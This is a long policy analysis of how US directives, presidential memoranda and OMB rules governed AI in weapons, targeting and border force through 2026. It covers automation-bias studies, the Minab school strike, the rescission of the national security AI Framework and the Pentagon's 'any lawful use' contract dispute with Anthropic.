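The Framework did apply to the CIA. It covered the whole intelligence community, and AI that guides a weapon is part of a national security system. The CIA could not, for example, use AI to estimate civilian casualties unless a trained person oversaw the estimate. If the drone's AI also counted as high-impact, the White House required people to consider or oversee its decisions.

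That is a smaller human role than the Directive requires. The Framework did not require the CIA to design the weapon to allow for human judgment or to get senior officials' approval before developing it. As with other weapons, it was also unclear whether the oversight practices applied at all.

Human Rights Watch complained in 2023 that the Directive left out the CIA despite the agency's "active role in the use of armed drones". The Directive could not legally cover the CIA because the Secretary of Defense can't give orders to a separate agency. A president can, and did so in NSM-25. The memorandum called for consistent rules across agencies only as far as their different authorities and missions allowed, which may be why the White House did not extend the Directive to the CIA.

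The civilian rules do not fill these gaps. In April 2025, OMB replaced the earlier rules with memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which only encourages intelligence agencies to follow its practices for high-impact AI. A footnote directs readers to other policies for national security systems, including the Directive and the intelligence community's ethics principles, but does not mention the Framework, which was still in force.

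### A cyber tool that picks its own targets

Paragraph 1.1.b(1) of the Directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Directive therefore would not cover a program that uses a trained model to decide which computers to disable in an enemy's network. Once a military unit released it, the program would select and attack targets without further input, much like an autonomous weapon.

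The Department of Defense applied the Directive to non-kinetic force as well, so the lack of an explosion does not explain the exclusion. The Directive covers a jammer that chooses which radars to disrupt (though the jammer may be exempt from senior review), but not a program that shuts down the same radars through their network.

The Directive does not explain why it excludes cyber tools. One possible reason is that its rules suit physical weapons better. A geographic limit, for example, is hard to apply to a program that may pass through servers in several countries. But a time limit or a list of permitted targets would make as much sense for the program as for a munition, so this reason would not justify excluding cyber tools from every rule.

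The Framework had no such exclusion, and one entry on its high-impact list concerned malicious software that allowed AI to act "automatically and without human oversight". On a narrow reading, the entry applied only if the AI wrote or rewrote code in a way that risked certain kinds of harm. The grammar better fits a broader reading, under which the entry also applied if the AI spread by itself or damaged or disrupted critical infrastructure.

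Neither reading depends on who chooses the targets. A program with fixed code that stayed inside one military network might therefore have fallen outside the presumption. It would still very probably have been high-impact under the general test, because it would act directly on the model's output and a wrong choice could create serious risks.

The agency would then have had to provide appropriate human consideration or oversight. An officer could probably have met this requirement by approving the program's release and monitoring its progress, without approving each computer it attacked. The agency's Chief AI Officer could also have waived the requirement if it created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

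Neither document covered a computer worm that finds its targets by following fixed rules. The Directive excludes it as a cyber capability, and the Framework did not apply because the worm uses no AI. The law of war can still limit its use.

### An unarmed drone that recognizes a face

An unarmed drone films a man on a road, and its software matches his face to a photograph of an enemy commander. The drone sends his position to the pilot of a crewed aircraft, who bombs him.

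Paragraph 1.1.b(2) excludes "unarmed platforms" from the Directive, even if they are autonomous. This makes sense for a drone that maps flood damage, but it also means the Directive doesn't require testing of an unarmed drone's face recognition, even when it leads to a strike.

Whether the Directive covers any part of the strike depends on the weapon the aircraft uses. The Directive covers a missile that homes in on the target by itself, which counts as a semi-autonomous weapon. But the Department of Defense excluded munitions that an operator guides manually, and gave laser-guided munitions as an example. If the pilot uses a laser-guided bomb, the Directive does not cover the drone, the bomb or the pilot's decision. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply.

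Human Rights Watch discussed critics' complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The group acknowledged that the 2023 revisions could be seen as addressing this, since changes to an existing system can now trigger a review. Arming the drone in this example and letting it choose targets would require senior review. But the revisions do not cover a drone that stays unarmed while another aircraft attacks.

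The Framework was much more useful here. Its presumption for real-time biometric identification would have applied if the software relied only on the man's face. If the software also relied on other information, the general test probably would have applied, because a pilot several kilometers away can't check a face and the match would almost certainly have been a principal basis for the attack.

The White House required agencies to check for bias, including by comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, which is a concern with face recognition. Agencies also had to train the "consumers of AI outputs", which would include the pilot. The White House separately barred agencies from using biometrics alone to infer someone's ethnicity or religion, so the drone could not have searched the road for members of an ethnic group.

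The Framework still left the required human role vague. Someone had to consider or oversee decisions based on the match, but no analyst had to compare the two faces before the pilot attacked.

### An armed robot at the border

Suppose a border agency installs a robot beside a fence. The robot uses AI to detect people climbing over and fires rubber bullets at them. It is not part of a national security system.

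The Directive does not apply to the robot, again because of paragraph 1.1.a. The Framework did not apply either, because its scope clause covered only AI "being used as a component of an NSS" (national security system). The robot therefore came under OMB's civilian rules, first M-24-10 and, since April 2025, M-25-21.

OMB's list of presumed safety risks in M-24-10 included kinetic force and a robot's movements in a law enforcement setting. The presumption in M-25-21 is narrower, covering robots and "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack or active defense" only if they could cause significant injury to people. Rubber bullets should qualify because they can blind someone, but an agency might argue that pepper spray does not.

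For high-impact AI, OMB requires "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases", and a fail-safe where practicable. This does not clearly require a guard to approve each shot. M-25-21 also dropped M-24-10's requirement to identify decisions that needed additional human oversight. People affected by an AI-enabled decision should be able to get a timely human review when appropriate, but that review would come too late for someone the robot had already shot.

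Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were following these practices, and must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply. But pilot programs of limited scale and duration are exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them, though they must still follow the practices where practicable. The first few robots on a stretch of border could therefore face the weakest rules when the agency knows least about how they behave.

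M-25-21 also does not cover machines that follow only fixed, human-defined rules. A border agency's gun that fired at anything breaking a light beam would fall outside OMB's AI rules, the Directive and the Framework, although constitutional limits on the use of force would still apply. The Directive would cover a similar gun at an Army base.

Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control. OMB's 2024 rules partly address the objection, but they are general rules for AI and do not require officials outside the agency to approve a weapon in advance.

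OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) summarized comments on the draft of M-24-10, including a concern that agencies would apply the exemption for national security systems to systems with only a minimal national security purpose, including AI used in policing and immigration. After OMB issued the final version, the ACLU, a civil liberties group, said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut the memorandum's protections".

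OMB replied that it had no choice, because Executive Order 14110 had left national security systems to a separate memorandum. It added that agencies should not apply the "national security system" label lightly, because a statute limits which systems qualify and the label brings strict cybersecurity requirements. These constraints give agencies some reason not to use the label just to avoid OMB's rules.

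While the Framework was in force, relabeling the robot would have gained the agency little beyond avoiding publicity, because the Framework's presumption about kinetic force covered domestic and immigration cases. The concern became more serious when NSPM-11 rescinded the Framework, because what the agency could gain by relabeling now depends on whatever rules replace it.

### Exports

The two documents did little about exports, though their scope clauses do not show this. Under paragraph 1.2.e of the Directive, the Department of Defense handles sales and transfers of autonomous weapons through its existing processes for protecting technology and disclosing information to foreign governments. The Under Secretary for Policy approves the department's position on these sales and transfers.

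That paragraph does not require an exported weapon to have passed senior review, or the buyer to promise to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Officials could presumably ask for such a promise in a particular sale, but the Directive doesn't require it. The Framework didn't apply to a company selling its own weapon to a foreign army, because it covered only AI developed, used or bought by or for the US government.

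The International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard and Human Rights Watch argued that the Directive "does nothing to curb the proliferation" of these weapons. Human Rights Watch added that the United States loses exclusive control of a weapon once it leaves the country. The government maintains that existing processes are enough. Avoiding a second export system is reasonable, but officials could add a question about human judgment to the existing one. At present, a foreign army could buy an American weapon designed for close supervision and use it with almost no supervision, without anyone violating the Directive.

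Washington has preferred to address other countries' conduct through voluntary commitments such as the Political Declaration. Human Rights Watch reported that a 2021 US proposal for a common code of conduct won little support, while more than 70 countries considered a binding treaty necessary.

### Secrecy

At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, a Pentagon official said staff were "constantly having conversations" about which weapons fell under the Directive, but would not discuss individual weapons. Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent so that outsiders can monitor how the policy works.

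There are good reasons to keep some details secret, since an enemy who knew which decoys had fooled a munition in testing could build more of them. But this doesn't justify withholding the number of weapons that officials have approved, rejected or exempted through a waiver. The Framework required the Pentagon to publish a yearly count of its waivers for high-impact AI, so the government evidently thought it could release totals safely.

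Public AI inventories leave out most military uses of force too. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to list a use if they are unsure whether to include it, but excludes AI in national security systems and the intelligence community. M-25-21 also exempts the Pentagon from listing its individual uses. The border robot should therefore appear in a public inventory, but the CIA's drone and the military's cyber tool would not.

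Congress set some of these limits. OMB explained in 2024 that the law requiring inventories exempts the Pentagon and does not cover the intelligence community. Some commenters had also warned that publishing inventories could help malicious actors.

### No outside enforcer

The Framework required agencies to have a process for investigating misuse of AI. The White House suggested that each agency's oversight officials accept anonymous complaints where appropriate, and report misuse to the agency's leaders and, as appropriate, to the president's national security adviser. A CIA analyst who saw colleagues ignore the rules could have reported them, but all of the officials handling the report worked for the president.

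OMB can at least check on civilian agencies from outside. In 2023, commenters urged it to set penalties for breaking its AI rules, including by tying agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB answered that it already had several ways to oversee agencies and saw no need to commit to particular penalties in advance, especially ones that the relevant statutes and orders did not specify. This lets OMB decide later how to respond to violations, but an agency may assume that it won't be penalized.

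In NSPM-11, the White House made commanders, directors and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for respecting civil liberties and privacy, but created no outside enforcer for national security AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the memorandum's references to such rights as "lip service". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) defended the change by saying that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". That is an argument for fewer rules, but it doesn't explain why agencies should be the main judges of whether they follow the rules that remain.

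The table below gives the position on the four uses of force before NSPM-11 rescinded the Framework.

| Case | Directive | Framework | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed CIA drone | Did not apply, because the CIA is outside the Pentagon | Applied, but it was unclear whether AI in weapons needed the high-impact practices | No duty to design for human judgment and no senior review |
| Cyber tool that picks its own targets | Excluded as a cyberspace capability | Applied if the tool used AI, and probably required human consideration or oversight | Tools that follow fixed rules escaped both documents |
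| Unarmed drone with face recognition | Excluded the drone, but might cover the aircraft's missile | Applied, and very probably treated the face match as high-impact | No specific duty for a person to check the match before the attack |
| Border robot outside a national security system | Did not apply, because the agency is outside the Pentagon | Did not apply, which left the robot to OMB's civilian rules | Pilot programs could skip many safeguards, and nobody outside the agency had to approve the robot |

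## Does human approval of an AI recommendation amount to human judgment?

Human approval amounts to judgment only if the person has a fair chance of noticing a bad recommendation and is free to reject it. In recent experiments, military personnel did not automatically accept a machine's advice. But the 2026 strike on a school at Minab, in Iran, suggests that even a careful reviewer can approve the wrong target when relying on the same outdated record as everyone else.

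### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado jet and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile heading for the battery's radar, and the crew accepted that classification. The case became a standard example of automation bias.

The crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Researchers call it *algorithm aversion* when people reject a machine's advice in favor of their own judgment, even when the machine is more reliable.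 Training that only made people more suspicious of machines would not have helped the *Vincennes* crew, though it might have saved the Tornado.

### What the experiments found

Until recently, much of the experimental evidence came from civilians. In 2022 Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries and found that people who knew a little about AI tended to rely on it too much, while those who knew more were better at judging when to trust it.

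Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. Cadets then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They also told cadets that the adviser had either been tested extensively or was still being tested.

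The comparison group was 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustments for age, sex, skill at the task, and trust in and knowledge of AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians) do not overlap.

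Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds, against 4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made hardly any difference. This is encouraging for proposals to give officers measured error rates for their software, because these future officers seem to have paid attention to that kind of information.

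Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. That figure is probably too high. The calculation for cadets uses 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to reject.

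The experiment has other limits. Its participants were cadets rather than experienced targeting officers, and fewer than half of those invited took part. It also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the software raised no alert. Such errors matter for software that checks for civilians near a target.

A very accurate system may also be harder to supervise than the one in the experiment. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets' adviser was wrong often enough to keep them alert, but an officer whose software has been right for three weeks has less reason to check its next recommendation closely.

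*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments that used a replica of a military decision-support system with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, wrote in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warned that this was a single study with clear limitations.

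The Israeli study mainly compared officers' willingness to approve, which is different from their ability to spot a wrong target. An explanation that makes officers more comfortable with software helps if the software is right, but could make things worse if it is wrong.

Schneier (2026) posted the study's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and a reader wondered whether soldiers behave differently when they know researchers are watching. The reader cited reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from a system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, whoever set that level exercised much of the judgment in Gaza before any operator saw a name.

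*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that AI inputs made no detectable difference to participants' decisions. Together, these studies give little support to the common assumption that soldiers will automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. But none of them reproduced the pace of a real air campaign or the accompanying pressure from superiors.

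### AI on the first day of the Iran war

The war with Iran is the largest field case so far. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from Maven. AI's general role in the campaign is undisputed. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, spoke publicly of using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react.

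It is much less clear how many of the 1,000 targets came from software. NOTUS wrote that Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks on the first day. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* went further, saying that Claude, inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The claim that Claude picked 1,000 targets is therefore unproven, and may come from mistaking the number of strikes for the number of suggestions.

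### What is known about Minab

On that first day, 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to KEYT.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its site had once been inside the base. Amnesty International examined satellite images and found that a wall had appeared between the school and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016, Air Force Times reported. By 2026 the school had its own website.

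Outdated data is the best-supported explanation for the strike. In March, a person familiar with the preliminary inquiry said Central Command had relied on coordinates based on old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

Bloomberg published a fuller account in September, based on officials who knew the investigation's findings. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarized Bloomberg's account as saying that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes at the site, including separate entrances and a playground, but that nobody had entered them in the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, described a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not exchange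 information.

AI's part in the mistake is less certain. The officials in Bloomberg's account listed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI among the failures. Their account deserves weight because they knew the findings, but they spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. "Heavy reliance" could mean that software nominated the school, moved an old entry up a list, or passed the entry along faster than anyone could recheck it. No public evidence establishes which of these happened, if any.

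The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing what it knows. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked it whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Central Command received the independent investigation's findings in April, KEYT reported, and an official blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On 19 May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). By late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings, O'Connor wrote.

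### How much review can 1,000 targets get?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval might not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions, partly because AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The first day of the Iran war seems to illustrate the point, since 1,000 targets in a day is an average of one about every 86 seconds.

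Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day means finishing one every 86 seconds on average, but each review can take longer because many people can work at once. At ten minutes per target, the reviews would take about 167 hours in total. That requires seven reviewers at a time, or 21 people in eight-hour shifts. An hour per target would require 42 reviewers at a time, which a large military can staff.

A military may not employ those reviewers, since one attraction of targeting software is that it needs fewer people. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps needed only about 20 people for targeting with Maven, according to a 2024 CSET study that Kahn and colleagues cite. Working eight-hour shifts, 20 people would have 9,600 minutes between them, or just under ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets if they did nothing else. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, told GZERO Media (2026) that language models had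 raised the number of targets Maven could process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000. At that rate, the same 20 people would have less than two minutes for each target.

Planners can also vet targets in advance. A radar station or naval base may have been on a list for years before a war, so the pace of strikes on the first day is weak evidence of how long analysts spent on each target. The school at Minab seems to have been a target of this kind. The *Washington Post*, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Vetting in advance gives analysts more time, but buildings can change afterward, so someone has to check them again before the strike.

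Extra time would not necessarily have saved the school, either. An officer could have spent an hour with the main database and found only a Guard Corps facility at the site, though a minute with a recent satellite image might have revealed the playground. Above all, a reviewer needs information that does not come from the same source as the recommendation.

There is also reason for caution about the West Point results, because Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, where cadets could check the AI's advice against the picture. They left out the harder rounds, in which one feature of the aircraft was completely hidden, because the cadets could not check the advice there. On the reported facts, the officer who approved the Minab strike was in a situation more like the harder rounds.

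According to *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*, discussion of the legal duty to verify targets in AI-assisted targeting has so far focused on human operators, especially their available time, knowledge and biases. After Minab, the question of who updates the database seems at least as important.

Software can also filter out options before a commander sees them, so that even a skeptical commander can't choose them. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguished this filtering from classic automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the recommended one.

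Finally, the reviewer has to be free to refuse. Suppose a headquarters expects 50 approved targets by noon, and an officer must write a justification for each rejection but not for each approval. Even with plenty of time and good images, that officer could feel pressure to approve. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with senior officers, and training operators to resist automation bias would not fix it.

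There are signs of such pressure in the Iran campaign, but no proof that it affected any particular strike. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military was using targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". To leaders who think this way, each refusal looks like lost output. A low refusal rate would not prove that reviewers were under pressure, because the recommendations might be good. A better test would be to put known errors into practice lists and count how many the reviewers catch.

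The freedom to refuse a recommendation also matters when the target is lawful. Shereshevsky argues, drawing on work with Yuval Shany, that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and that armies have often held back, sometimes only because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Even if every target were lawful and correctly identified, striking them all could cause far more destruction than before. Someone has to decide whether a lawful strike is worth carrying out, and reviewers who check only whether the target is military do not make that decision.

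Neither the Framework nor the Directive guaranteed that reviewers would have enough time, separate evidence, or protection if they rejected a recommendation. The Framework's required training on automation bias was useful against over-trust, but it would have done little about errors in a database or pressure from a superior to decide quickly.

### Do people make fewer mistakes without AI?

People also strike the wrong targets without AI. The *Vincennes* crew did, and so did the Rangers in Ramos's account of a 2009 firefight. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The US government blamed outdated maps and databases, and officials describe much the same failure at Minab.

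Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses, has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". Software could challenge such assumptions well. It could compare each site on a target list with new satellite images and flag any that had acquired a wall or a playground, and it could do this for thousands of sites every week, which analysts could not. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has moved in this direction since Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence.

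AI could be useful as a second check even if it were less accurate than people. In 2024 figures that Air Force Times repeated, Maven was right about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. The software has probably improved since, but the old figures still illustrate how a second check works. If the two made their mistakes independently on a yes-or-no question, both would be wrong only about 6 percent of the time. They would also disagree in about 43 percent of cases, and someone would need time to resolve each disagreement. A headquarters that adopts AI to save that time loses most of the benefit. The benefit also shrinks if the same things, such as camouflage or an old database entry, cause errors by both the analyst and the program.

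There is little public evidence that AI has reduced mistakes in actual operations. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after the military adopted Maven would not by itself show that the software caused it, since the fighting may have changed too. But anyone who claims AI makes strikes safer should be able to support the claim with figures, and the Pentagon has the best access to them.

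Lewis told O'Connor that AI can speed up errors if it only copies what the military already does. Lewis thinks the biggest risk depends more on "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards" than on whether a human or a machine decides. Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The case for using AI to check human targeting is therefore stronger than the case for using it to generate targets faster, but the military has mostly been buying AI for speed.

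One of Shabibi's cases shows how hard it can be to count errors. During the 2019 raid in Syria that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm laborers driving home from work. If so, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged who was in it. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so the strike may not count as a mistake in any official record of how well Maven works.

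## What replaced the framework after June 2026?

As far as the public record shows, nothing had replaced the Framework's rules on the use of force by early December 2026. President Trump rescinded them on 5 June and ordered new rules by 3 September, but no published version had turned up. The latest public version of the Directive was still the one from 2023. By then, much of the argument over limits on autonomous weapons had moved to contracts and two lawsuits between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

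### What NSPM-11 rescinded and ordered

The White House's NSPM-11 "hereby rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and "associated guidance". That guidance almost certainly includes the Framework, because Biden had ordered it in NSM-25, although NSPM-11 does not name it. A Pentagon web page on AI still listed the Framework in August 2026, but the page was more likely out of date than a sign that the department thought the Framework was still in effect.

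The rescission took effect at once, while officials had 90 days to write the replacements. These were:

- an update to the Directive, from the Secretary of Defense
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, from the director of OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems
- a classified annex on sensitive issues.

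It is less clear what happened to agencies' own instructions for carrying out the Framework. "Associated guidance" could cover those too. But the president told agencies to update their own policies after the new guidance came out, which suggests the existing ones stayed in place until then.

The new policy has four "pillars": adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance, which matters most for weapons, requires agencies to test their AI and ensure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives.

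A loitering munition that a crew can watch and call off is controllable in this sense. One with no radio link after launch is a harder case, because nobody can monitor it in flight. If that makes it uncontrollable, NSPM-11 is stricter than the 2023 Directive, which does not ban weapons that nobody can recall. However, an official could argue that it is controllable as long as people study the results and correct the software before the next flight.

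Neither term guarantees human judgment. A munition could be steerable, in that it pursues exactly the objective its makers gave it, even if the commander who launched it never considered who else was in the area. The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention human judgment. It mentions human oversight once, in a complaint that America's competitors use AI with "little regard" for it.

The accountability pillar is also narrower than its name suggests. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met, and those obligations concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and the privacy of American citizens. An officer who approves an AI-recommended strike on the wrong building abroad has not obviously breached any of them, though the officer still answers to superiors and the law of war, as before.

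### Which rules on force have no public counterpart

Several of the Framework's rules have no equivalent in the public text, and others have only a much more general one.

| Framework rule | Closest public wording in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Agencies could not use AI to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions | None |
| AI could estimate civilian harm before a strike only after rigorous testing and with trained people overseeing it | A general duty to test AI, and a remark that AI can enable operations that "minimize harm to civilians" |
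| People had to consider or oversee decisions based on high-impact AI | AI must be controllable |
| Operators needed training on each high-impact tool and its risks, and agencies had to counter automation bias | A general curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations |
| Agencies had to presume that AI was high-impact if it tracked people by biometrics alone for military action | None |
| Military AI had to adhere to the Political Declaration | AI must operate in accordance with applicable laws and policies |
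| The national security adviser received a yearly inventory of high-impact uses | The adviser receives reports of exceptions for certain suppliers, and the governance policy must include reporting requirements |

Losing a written rule does not always change practice. Keeping a person in charge of nuclear decisions was policy long before the Framework, and nothing in NSPM-11 suggests that the president wants to change it. The military also still trains and qualifies the people who estimate civilian harm. The rule on those estimates is probably the more serious loss, because AI tools for the job already exist and a headquarters has reason to want faster answers. With the Framework's presidential prohibition gone, a commander who wants to use an untested tool is restrained only by the Pentagon's own procedures, which the Pentagon can change.

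The classified annex might restore some of these rules. NSM-25 had a classified annex too, but the Biden White House put its main rules on force in a public document.

The governance policy might restore others. The president wants it to "maximize consistency" with the rules for civilian AI, such as OMB's M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". That could bring back testing and human oversight for high-impact AI. Copying M-25-21 would make the rules stricter than the Framework's on one point. The Framework's presumption about measures for attack covered only domestic, immigration and US-person cases, but M-25-21's has no such limit, so agencies would have to presume that AI was high-impact when it controlled a strike on foreign soldiers.

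The drafters will probably not go that far. The White House complained in NSPM-11 that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", and the phrase "to the extent appropriate" lets the drafters omit whatever does not suit military operations. M-25-21 also offers no model for the nuclear rule, because it covers managing high-impact uses rather than banning particular ones.

### Three months past the deadline

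The Pentagon could have issued a new Directive without publishing it, but that would be surprising, because it published the 2012 and 2023 versions and must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days. The 2023 rules on human judgment, testing and senior review therefore almost certainly still apply. The lack of a published annex is little evidence either way, since the annex is classified.

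The update could "radically" change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare, as the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients in June, but NSPM-11 does not require it to. The president did not tell the Secretary to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", or to loosen senior review. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that leaves commanders' authority intact, and must fit the four pillars. Either a light edit of the 2023 text or a much more permissive document could meet these requirements.

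Outsiders may find it hard to tell what has changed in practice, even when the revised text appears. A member of Congress questioned the planned revision within days of the order. DefenseScoop (2026) noted that the department had been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the existing Directive to specific weapons.

The Pentagon has begun reorganizing around autonomous weapons before the new rules are out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Any weapons the command fields before the new Directive appears will have to pass the reviews in the 2023 text unless they are exempt or get a waiver.

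The department also has its own "Responsible AI" principles, which never depended on the Framework. They consist of the 2020 ethical principles and six broader tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, which Congress's auditors published on 14 October 2026, reviewed how well the department was carrying them out. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February, and the auditors surveyed officials from ten projects, some of which involved identifying targets automatically.

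According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after it was deployed. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The office that helps teach these principles across the department had permission to hire ten people but had only three in February, and the auditors thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other positions. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets were a memo and "not a department instruction".

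### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon had also changed what it meant by responsible AI. In January 2026 it issued a new AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. GAO reported that, under this strategy, responsible AI means using models free of "usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is a supplier's list of prohibited uses of its product. Also in January, Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

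Under such a clause, a supplier cannot object to a legal use of its model, even if it thinks the model is too unreliable for the job. The remaining limits come from statutes, the law of war and the Pentagon's own policies, and the Pentagon can rewrite those policies without asking the supplier. Hegseth explained the reasoning in a speech at SpaceX that month. NPR quoted him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI does not quite do what people want.

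The Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the "all lawful uses" clause, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

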